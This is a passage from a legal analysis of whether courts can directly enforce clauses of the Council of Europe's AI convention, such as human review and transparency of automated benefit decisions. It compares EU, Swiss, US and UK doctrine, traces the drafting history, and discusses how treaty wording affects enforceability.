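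The agency's better reply relies on the word "applicable". If the guarantees are those of the applicable law, a judge applying Article 15(1) must look to rules that already exist. Paragraph 103 likewise describes the duty as one to keep existing guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. Lena can rely on any other law that entitles her to reasons and a proper review, but if there is none, Article 15(1) does not entitle her to them, because the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

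The example of human review also helps Lena less than it first seems to. A review can take place after the decision, and a human judge is about to hear her appeal, so the agency could argue that the appeal gives her the guarantee.

The court would then consider whether the system has a "significant impact" on human rights, a threshold that paragraph 101 leaves each party to assess. Article 1(2) also requires parties to adopt or maintain measures to give effect to all the convention's provisions, including Article 15(1). In *Glatzel*, the Court of Justice relied on little more than a clause of that type to refuse direct effect to the UN disability convention.

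Lena can answer some of this. Courts are part of the state, so a judge can carry out the examination that paragraph 101 leaves to the parties. The same paragraph mentions "specific new obligations", which suggests that the articles on remedies and safeguards do more than repeat existing law. The word "effective" must also add something. A right to reasons does not let her contest the score if it produces only one standard sentence, and neither does an appeal if the judge cannot find out what the score was based on.

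This reading is persuasive and probably describes what Article 15(1) is for. But a court would not need to give the clause direct effect to apply it. A judge who agreed with Lena could interpret the national duty to give reasons consistently with the convention and annul the refusal on that basis. Most judges would prefer this to being the first to hold that a framework convention on AI gives people rights they can enforce directly.

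### What the Swiss government concluded

The Swiss Federal Office of Justice considered the question in *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen*, a 184-page legal analysis that informed the government's choice of how to regulate AI.

The office starts from the case law of the Federal Supreme Court, which looks at more than a clause's wording. The court is more willing to apply a clause directly when there is a strong need to protect the individual. It is more cautious if the subject is complex, if a judge would find the individual case hard to assess, or if the ruling would cost the state a lot or affect it as a whole. It also holds back when it would have to make a political judgment.

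These factors favor different outcomes in Lena's case. She badly needs protection, and reviewing one file is not difficult. But letting every applicant with a low score demand a full human review might be expensive, and the agency would make that argument in court.

The office concludes that the convention generally addresses states and is not directly applicable, citing the duty in Article 1(2) to adopt measures. It acknowledges that a court could decide otherwise in a particular case and that the case law might develop. Its conclusion is the executive's view and does not bind the courts. Swiss judges test individual clauses, so a claimant could still argue that Article 15(1) is an exception to this general conclusion.

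The analysis also describes a possible case in which someone sues because the state has failed to carry out the convention, and the court agrees that the legislature must act. If the clause did not specify how, the court would only call on the legislature to act, in what Swiss lawyers call an *Appellentscheid*, and Lena would win without benefiting.

Switzerland therefore needs an implementing law. Under Article 164 of its constitution, important rules on people's rights and duties must be in a federal statute, so the government could not rely on circulars alone, even though the Explanatory Report would allow them. The 26 cantons would have to implement the convention in their own fields, which include most of education. If a canton refused Lena a cantonal benefit, the relevant rules might have to come from that canton.

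According to the law firm Wenger Vieli's commentary *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, the Swiss government has chosen to implement the convention with targeted rules instead of copying the EU's AI Act. The Federal Office of Justice invited outside participants to a working day on the law on 27 October 2025. Its papers for that day, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), list nine topics, including automated decisions, oversight and transparency.

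One paper explains why Swiss law falls short of Article 16 of the convention, on managing risks. Swiss data protection law requires an impact assessment before some high-risk uses of personal data. But an AI system can cause harm without processing personal data, and the assessment does not necessarily cover every fundamental right, such as protection against discrimination. Another paper finds no directly applicable ban on any AI system in the convention. Article 16(4) obliges states only to assess whether they need to ban uses that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights.

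Switzerland has signed the AI convention but not ratified it. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, nevertheless advises public bodies to prepare for the "ratified" convention. It also advises them to follow the consultation under way, but that consultation has not yet opened.

### Lena's appeal in six legal systems

The table assumes that the convention is in force and binds the country concerned, or the EU in its place. No court has ruled on any of these clauses, so the entries are predictions based on how courts in each system have treated similar wording.

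| Legal system | Articles 8 and 12 | Article 14(2)(c) | Article 15(1) | Article 15(2) | What would help Lena more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No direct effect | Probably no direct effect | Probably no direct effect, but useful for interpreting EU law | No direct effect | Data protection law, and later the AI Act's right to an explanation |
| France | Same as EU | Same as EU | Same as EU, though the French test alone would leave it open | Same as EU | The French statute on decisions based on algorithms |
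| Netherlands | Same as EU | Same as EU | Same as EU, though she would have a fair chance under the Dutch test alone | Same as EU | The duty to give reasons, and the right to private life |
| Switzerland | Not directly applicable | Unlikely, except against a rule that blocks complaints | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely | The constitutional right to be heard, and later the implementing law |
| United States | Not self-executing | Not self-executing | Not self-executing if the Senate declares so, and doubtful otherwise | Not self-executing | Constitutional due process |
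| United Kingdom | No effect without an Act | No effect without an Act | No effect without an Act | No effect without an Act | The Human Rights Act and data protection law |

France and the Netherlands follow the EU because they take part in the convention only through it. This disadvantages a Dutch claimant, because a Dutch judge would have to apply the Court of Justice's stricter approach instead of the Dutch Supreme Court's test, which is probably the most favourable of the six to Article 15(1).

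The Court of Justice of the EU could still take account of Article 15(1) in a case about the GDPR or the AI Act. For example, it could combine the article with the Charter right to an effective remedy, as it did with another treaty clause in *Protect*.

In France, Lena might not need the convention. A 2016 French statute requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision and, if the person asks, to explain the main rules the algorithm follows. Lena's one-sentence refusal would fail that requirement if it did not mention the score. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court held in 2017, without relying on an AI treaty, that authorities must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind software they use for decisions on nitrogen pollution, so that people can challenge the results. A Dutch judge could apply the same reasoning to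 a benefit score.

All five clauses get the same result in the British row because judges do not reach the wording of a treaty that Parliament has not enacted. If an Act gave the convention's text the force of law, as the Human Rights Act did for most of the European Convention on Human Rights, the differences between the clauses would matter. British lawyers would probably cite Article 15(1) most.

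### National security and defence

Some uses of AI fall outside the convention, however precise its clauses are. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. This wording comes from the 1949 statute of the Council of Europe, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

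The national security exception covers individual uses of an AI system, not the system as a whole. According to the Explanatory Report, it applies only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, and ordinary law enforcement stays within the convention. If police used facial recognition to find shoplifters, the convention would apply. If the security service used the same software to follow suspected spies, the government would not have to apply the convention to that use, even if a private contractor ran the software.

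The convention does not specify who decides whether an activity concerns national security. Governments would claim that it does, and many judges would be reluctant to disagree, as the British courts were over the F-35 parts. A claimant would do better to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exception for national security. Under Article 8, a state has to justify secret surveillance even when its purpose is national security.

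The EU has been especially careful about national security. Its AI Act excludes systems used only for that purpose. When the Council of the European Union approved the AI convention, it told the Commission not to discuss national security activities in the Conference of the Parties or take a position on them.

So even if the United States and China both joined the convention, it would not be easier to enforce the principle Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The United States has signed the convention. China did not take part in the drafting and could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it.

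### Who checks whether governments comply

If courts rarely apply the convention directly, most of the pressure on governments to comply will have to come from other sources. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one effective body to oversee compliance. This can be a new body or an existing one, such as the party's data protection authority.

These bodies must work independently and impartially, but the commentary defines this loosely as "functional" independence, which may include oversight functions inside government bodies that assess or supervise AI systems. This would weaken an argument like the one Hugh Glenister won in South Africa about the anti-corruption police. A government that put its AI regulator inside a ministry could cite that passage to argue that the drafters had foreseen the arrangement.

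The bodies oversee the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so each will mostly apply its own country's implementing law. If a country implemented Article 8 through an ethics code, its regulator would have little more than that code to enforce.

At the international level, the parties supervise each other through the Conference of the Parties, a body of their own representatives set up under Article 23. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it whenever necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for it. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so a single government could delay them.

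The Conference decides the format of the reports each party must submit, and the convention does not require governments to publish them. A report that became public could be useful evidence in court, particularly if it described safeguards that an agency had not put in place.

The Conference's recommendations on interpretation will not be binding, but the Explanatory Report describes them as a joint expression of the parties' opinion, which each party should take into account in good faith. If the Conference recommended reading Article 15(1) to require that a trained official review each automated refusal, Lena's argument would be much stronger, because the agency could no longer claim that the parties had left the matter open.

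Under Article 29, two parties in a dispute may also ask the Conference to help them settle it, but only if both agree. The convention itself gives no party the right to take another to the International Court of Justice.

According to the Swiss analysis, someone could cite the AI convention before the European Court of Human Rights in connection with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court might, for example, treat a state's failure to carry out the AI convention as part of a failure to protect private life. Claimants who lost in national courts could take this route against Switzerland or Norway, but not against the six of the 21 signatories that are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU).

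## Wording that opens or closes the door to the courts

The first draft of the AI convention, from June 2022, contained a clause that would have helped Lena more than anything in the final text. It would have given people "a right to human review" when an AI system took or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights. Negotiators removed that right before they finished in March 2024. Such drafting choices settle much of what a court can later do with a treaty, and governments often know this when they make them.

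### How human review left the AI convention

In December 2020, a Council of Europe committee compared an ordinary convention with a looser form, the framework convention. According to the committee's feasibility study, both bind states equally, but ratifying a framework convention "would not suffice" for people to invoke rights, because each state would also have to legislate. The study gave arguments for both forms without choosing one, and a Council of Europe leaflet gives its conclusion as "a convention or framework convention". When governments later chose a framework convention, they had therefore been warned that it would keep most claims out of court.

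When negotiations began, it was still undecided whether the treaty would be called a framework convention. The word "Framework" is in square brackets in the titles of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed, and *Revised Zero Draft* (2023). By July 2023, both the brackets and the right to human review had been removed.

| Draft | Human review of decisions | Dealing with a machine |
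|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A right to it | A right to know, and the option of a human where appropriate |
| January 2023 | A right to it, in accordance with domestic law | The same |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned, only "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" | The same, unless the use of AI is obvious |
| December 2023 | Parties recognise its importance, with "oversight" as an alternative | A duty to notify people, with "seek to" in brackets, and no option of a human |
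| March 2024 (final wording) | Not mentioned | A duty to "seek to ensure" notice, as appropriate for the context |

In *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, Amoroso (2026) traces this history and asks who was responsible. The drafting group met behind closed doors, so there is no public record of the arguments. The United States reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement, and critics saw the weaker text as a concession to win signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. That account rests on press reports and commentary, and Stoyanova warns that individual states' influence on the text is hard to document.

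Others in the Council of Europe objected at the time. In March 2024, as the talks were ending, its Commissioner for Human Rights asked for an explicit right to human review. The following month, its Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked governments to put that right back into Article 15, but they did not.

The deletion could hurt Lena in court. Her agency would point to the drafts and argue that governments had considered a right to human review and rejected it. She could answer that they replaced it with a broader phrase that can include human review, and that nobody knows why because the talks were secret. Amoroso thinks the Explanatory Report makes human oversight the preferred safeguard but not a mandatory one, because the report uses the word "should". He instead looks for the duty in general human rights law, which obliges states to guard against foreseeable risks to people's rights.

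Even the 2022 draft would not have guaranteed her a win, because it left the exercise of the right, including the grounds for using it, to domestic law. The environmental group in the Slovak brown bear case lost because of a similar reference to national law.

Other clauses were weakened in the same way. The first draft required each party to take measures "in its domestic legislation" to give effect to the treaty's "principles, rules and rights". The final text accepts "legislative, administrative or other measures" and refers only to "provisions". The first draft also banned some practices, including public authorities' use of biometrics to infer people's emotions and certain kinds of social scoring that decide access to essential services. Under the final text, a party only has to assess whether it needs a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. That duty gives a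 claimant almost nothing to rely on in court, whereas a judge could apply a ban.

### The words inside a clause

The Paris Agreement on climate change nearly failed over one verb. The text delegates received on the last day provided that developed countries "shall" continue to lead with economy-wide emission targets. American officials objected, since a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, and the secretariat read out a change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. No court could treat the resulting sentence as a duty. The AI convention also uses verbs of different strengths. Most articles use "shall", but under Article 10(2) each party "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures" against inequality, which an American judge following *Medellín* would read as a promise of later action.

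The words after "shall" determine what the state owes. In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), each party "shall ensure" that privacy is protected when people build or use AI systems. In its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which has the final wording, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" it. Under the 2023 wording, a person whose privacy an agency had violated could argue that the state had failed to deliver the promised result. Under the final wording, the government can answer that it has measures and that one failure does not make them inadequate.

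A clause that begins with a person has a better chance in court than one that begins with "Each Party". The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention lists things that "any person shall be enabled" to do, such as finding out whether a file on them exists. Its 2018 revision adds a right for every individual to learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. This right is very close to what Lena wants, and Stoyanova notes that the AI convention has no provision like it.

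But naming the person in a treaty does not guarantee that they can rely on it in court. The 1981 convention also required each party to put its principles into national law, and the official commentary concluded that the convention was not self-executing and that people could not derive rights from it.

Qualifiers differ in how much they leave to the government. In the July 2023 draft, people had a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system "unless obvious from the circumstances". A judge can decide whether that exception applies by looking at the system. The final text instead qualifies the whole duty with "as appropriate for the context" and leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Drafters who want courts to apply a clause can usually turn a qualifier into a list of exceptions.

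A number makes a commitment easier to enforce in court if it applies to a specific party's conduct. The temperature limits in the Paris Agreement did not help the town of Grande-Synthe, since no judge could work out France's share from them. The Montreal Convention of 1999 caps what an airline owes a passenger for lost luggage, and courts routinely apply that cap because the treaty specifies who pays, to whom, and for what.

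Drafters can also write a rule that courts can apply without a number. A protocol to the agreement between the European Community and Turkey contains a standstill clause, which bars the parties from introducing "any new restrictions" on the freedom to set up a business. In *Savas* (2000), the case of a Turkish man who had overstayed his British visa and run several businesses, the Court of Justice gave the clause direct effect. The British court had to compare the current immigration rules with those in force in 1973, when the protocol first bound the United Kingdom, and disregard any tightening. The clause did not give Turkish citizens a right to enter Britain.

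An AI treaty could contain a similar clause that bars each party from reducing the review its law already provides for automated decisions. Each country's own law would then set the standard. Governments with weak protection would find this easy to accept, but their citizens would gain nothing from it.

### Who may go to court

The surest way to get judges to apply a treaty is to state in its text what they must do and when. The New York Convention does this for arbitration. Under the 1980 Hague convention on child abduction, if a parent has wrongfully taken a child abroad and less than a year has passed, the court or other authority "shall order the return of the child forthwith", subject to a few exceptions.

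Few treaties expressly let people rely on them in national courts, but the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union does. Under Article 4, people "shall in particular be able to rely directly" on any provision that meets the EU's conditions for direct effect. Britain's courts could not have applied this without a statute, so the article also requires the United Kingdom to comply through primary legislation, including by giving judges the power to disapply conflicting national rules. Parliament passed the necessary Act in January 2020, before Britain left.

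A duty to pass an implementing law is therefore most useful in dualist countries. In monist ones it can make a commitment harder to enforce, because a judge may conclude that the clause was meant for the legislature and decline to apply it. The social security protocol to Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the EU avoids this problem by requiring the parties to ensure that people can invoke the protocol in court, either directly or through legislation, depending on each state's constitution.

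The rest of that trade agreement shows that a treaty can describe court remedies in detail without giving anyone access to them. Its subsidy rules require that courts be able to review subsidy decisions and, in certain cases, order a company to pay the money back. But *Legal Structure, Rights and Enforceability* (2022), a chapter on the law of Brexit, explains that if Britain had failed to create those powers, an individual could not have challenged that failure in a British court. A general clause elsewhere in the agreement prevents such challenges.

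### Clauses that keep people out

Under Article 5, the general clause, nothing in the agreement confers rights on persons or lets anyone invoke it directly in the parties' legal systems, except for the social security protocol and, on the EU's side, the part on police and judicial cooperation. Article 30.6 of the EU's agreement with Canada, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, has nearly the same sentence. The second paragraph of Article 30.6 stops either side from letting people sue the other over a measure that breaches the agreement.

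Thym (2015), writing about a draft of the Canadian agreement, called the clause an official denial of direct effect. He linked it to reciprocity, the same concern that keeps WTO rules out of EU courts. Under the *Kupferberg* judgment, the parties to an agreement can decide whether it has direct effect. When they have done so in such a clause, the Court of Justice does not need to examine how precise the other provisions are.

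National legislation may still allow people to rely on an agreement in court despite such wording. Britain finished its trade negotiations with the EU days before the deadline and had no time to amend every affected law. Parliament therefore passed an Act in December 2020, section 29 of which gives existing law effect with whatever modifications are needed to implement the agreement. *Legal Structure, Rights and Enforceability* argued that a trader sued under an outdated customs rule could use this section to rely on the agreement, despite Article 5.

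The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view in July 2024, in *Lipton and another v BA Cityflyer Ltd*, a dispute over compensation for a cancelled flight. According to LawTeacher's summary of the judgment, the majority disagreed with the Court of Appeal and held that section 29 did not make the agreement modify domestic law automatically. Having Parliament enact a treaty's actual provisions is therefore a safer way to make the treaty change British law.

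The AI convention has no clause like Article 5, so judges are free to find direct effect in a particular article. But a government can still add a declaration against direct effect when it ratifies, as the US Senate routinely does. When Germany ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992, it declared that the convention did not apply directly in German law. It withdrew the declaration in 2010, after years of criticism from children's organisations. A state could also declare the opposite, for example that its courts may apply Article 15(1) of the AI convention directly. Such a declaration would place little extra burden on a government whose law already met the standard.

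### Rules that change after ratification

Drafters can leave a detail for later and still make it binding. The zero draft of the AI convention reserved an appendix for a method of assessing the risks of AI systems. The parties could revise the appendix by unanimous vote, and changes would take effect thirty days after the Secretary General received notice. The appendix was gone by January 2023. The July 2023 draft let the Conference of the Parties interpret the definition of an AI system as technology changed. In the final text, the Conference can only make recommendations on interpretation, which judges need not follow.

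The Montreal Convention goes much further. Every five years an official reviews its liability limits against inflation, and if prices have risen by more than 10%, the new limits take effect unless a majority of the parties object. The EU–Canada agreement falls in between. A joint committee can amend most annexes, but the parties may still put the change through their own approval procedures.

Drafters can also refer to standards that another body writes. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a national measure that conforms to certain international standards "shall be deemed to be necessary". Without that sentence, a panel would have to judge necessity itself. An AI treaty could presume that a scoring system is reliable if it passed a named technical test.

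This gives a judge something definite to apply, but the presumption would protect Lena's agency against her claim whenever the system had passed. Private bodies write many technical standards and sell the text, so she might also have to pay to read the standard that defeated her claim. A treaty could avoid both problems by letting claimants rebut the presumption and requiring the parties to publish any standard it names.

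### One transparency clause, written four ways

Suppose that governments want to promise people like Lena more transparency. These four versions are invented, but each follows a pattern in real texts.

- **Declaration:** "We recognise the importance of transparency when public authorities use AI to make decisions about people."
- **Framework clause:** "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure adequate transparency, as appropriate, when public authorities use AI to make decisions about people."
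- **Duty of result:** "Each Party shall ensure that anyone refused a benefit with the help of an AI system receives, with the refusal, a written list of the main factors behind the system's output."
- **Individual right:** "Anyone refused a benefit with the help of an AI system has a right to a written list of the main factors behind the system's output. If the authority does not provide the list within 30 days of a request, a court shall annul the refusal. Each Party shall ensure that people can invoke this article in its courts, directly or through legislation."

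The predictions assume that the three treaty clauses are in force for the country concerned, or for the EU, and that Britain has passed no implementing law.

| Version | Monist court, such as a Swiss one | EU Court of Justice | US court | UK court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nothing to apply | Nothing to apply | Nothing to apply | Nothing to apply |
| Framework clause | Not directly applicable | No direct effect, but can guide the reading of EU law | Not self-executing | No effect, and "adequate" protects the minister |
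| Duty of result | Probably directly applicable | Probably direct effect | Doubtful | No effect, but a minister could hardly claim to comply without the lists |
| Individual right | Directly applicable | Direct effect | A fair chance, unless the Senate declares otherwise | No effect until Parliament legislates |

In Europe, the biggest difference in whether courts can enforce a commitment is between a framework clause and a duty of result. A judge in Zurich or Luxembourg can check whether Lena's letter contains a list of factors. The Court of Justice enforced a similar duty in the case about the lagoon near Marseille, where the question was whether a power station had an authorisation.

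The duty of result could still be unenforceable in court if the treaty begins with a general duty to adopt "appropriate measures", because the Court might treat every provision as depending on further action, as it did in *Glatzel*. Drafters could prevent this by limiting the general duty to the other articles.

An American judge would ask who has to act under the duty of result. "Each Party shall ensure" can mean that agencies must send lists from now on, or that the government will arrange for them to do so. The individual right removes most of this doubt because it includes a command to courts. But its last sentence creates a new doubt, because "directly or through legislation" could suggest that the matter is for Congress. The phrase is there for countries like Britain. Drafters who cared most about American courts would leave it out and write that courts shall apply the article without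 further legislation. That would make the treaty harder for Britain to ratify.

In London, the first three versions give Lena no claim in her own right. Neither does the individual right without an Act of Parliament, and no court could order Parliament to pass one. But the clause would put the government clearly in breach of the treaty until Parliament passed the Act, and an Act that copied the clause's first two sentences would give Lena a claim that any judge could decide.

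The versions that courts can enforce would also constrain the agency more. It can easily list the factors behind a simple points formula, but it might be unable to do so for a large neural network, since even the designers of such systems often cannot trace how they reach a result. The agency would then have to stop using the network for refusals, or lose every appeal in which somebody asked for the list. Some governments would object to the clause for that reason.

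### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Several groups have drafted treaties against the most dangerous kinds of AI development. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until governments have proper safeguards, potentially for decades. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is meant as an illustration, and its drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law".

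Someone like Lena would hardly ever sue under an agreement of this type. The likely claimants are AI companies that want to continue training their models. If a British minister ordered a company to stop training a model and relied only on a ratified treaty, the company would win in court, because ministers cannot take away rights by making treaties. To give the same order, an American president would need an act of Congress, an existing statutory power or a self-executing treaty clause. So the courts could stop a government from keeping its promise, which is the reverse of the problem in most of the AI convention.

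The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, including by "enacting penal legislation". Legal systems generally require a national law that defines the offence before a court can convict anyone, so without such a clause prosecutors would have no offence to charge. *Bond*, the case of a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's mailbox, shows that the statute should also make clear how far it reaches.

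Timing matters more in an AI treaty than in a human rights treaty, since a company could finish a forbidden training run while parliament was still debating the bill. Drafters could require each government to have its implementing law in force before it deposits its ratification. That would slow down ratification, perhaps badly, but no party would be bound by a ban it could not enforce.

Judges could readily apply a limit on computing power, because it ties a number to an identifiable act. But better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so a cap that was right when the treaty was signed could soon be too high. The treaty would need a procedure for lowering the cap, and national statutes would have to allow for such changes.

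### Should negotiators want enforceable wording?

Governments have given four main reasons to prefer loose wording, and most of them appear in the 2020 feasibility study. The first is that strict treaties attract fewer members, and there is some evidence for this. The 2018 revision of the data protection convention, which gives individuals clearer rights, had not entered into force by the end of 2025, though this is partly because it needs 38 ratifications, an unusually high threshold.

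The AI convention offers little support for using vaguer wording to attract more parties. Negotiators may have given up human review to win over the United States, which signed, but no president has asked the Senate to approve ratification. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified, and its data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. Precise treaties can also attract many parties. The Montreal Convention has about 140, although governments may find it easier to agree on compensation for lost luggage than on limits to their own power over citizens.

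The study's second concern was that detailed rules might be premature and could hold back useful research. On defining AI, *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI* recounts the study's warning that a definition that is too technical may soon be obsolete, while one that is too vague may lead countries to apply the treaty differently. The study proposed a general treaty with more detailed protocols to follow. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine works this way. A protocol adopted the next year prohibits human cloning in a single sentence that any court could apply. But states can choose whether to ratify each protocol.

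Rules about procedure go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. A right to be given reasons for a refusal means much the same thing whether a clerk, a points formula or a neural network made the decision. But a maximum error rate might be too strict when governments agree on it and too lax five years later.

The third objection is that judges lack technical knowledge. The study raised it about the European Court of Human Rights, describing the court as overburdened and not necessarily equipped for such cases. National courts can appoint experts, and they regularly decide disputes about medicine and engineering. The objection is also stronger for vague clauses than for precise ones. A judge who has to decide whether oversight of a neural network is "adequate" needs to know a good deal about neural networks. To decide whether Lena received a list of factors, the judge only has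 to read her letter, although checking the list's accuracy might require an expert.

Enforceable wording exposes states to more lawsuits if their courts apply treaties directly. A Swiss agency could lose a case that nobody could bring against a British one under the same clause. This concern led to the exclusion clauses in the EU's trade agreements, and it is fair where countries trade concessions. It is weaker for promises about how a state treats its own residents, because Switzerland loses nothing to Britain when a Swiss judge orders an agency to give an applicant the reasons she was promised.

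Negotiators who still want equal burdens can use a clause like the one on social security in the EU–UK agreement, which avoids barring everyone from the courts. The obstacle is political, since a government willing to sign the framework clause may refuse the individual right because it expects to lose cases under it.

The case for enforceable wording is strongest for rights to notice, reasons and review by a person with authority to change the decision. Courts already know how to judge these, and a breach harms someone who can sue. The case is weakest for questions such as how safe an advanced model must be, because governments haven't agreed on a standard and a judge would have to invent one. A treaty could combine a short list of rights that courts can apply with looser safety duties that the parties supervise among themselves. The zero draft of the AI convention already partly took this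 approach.
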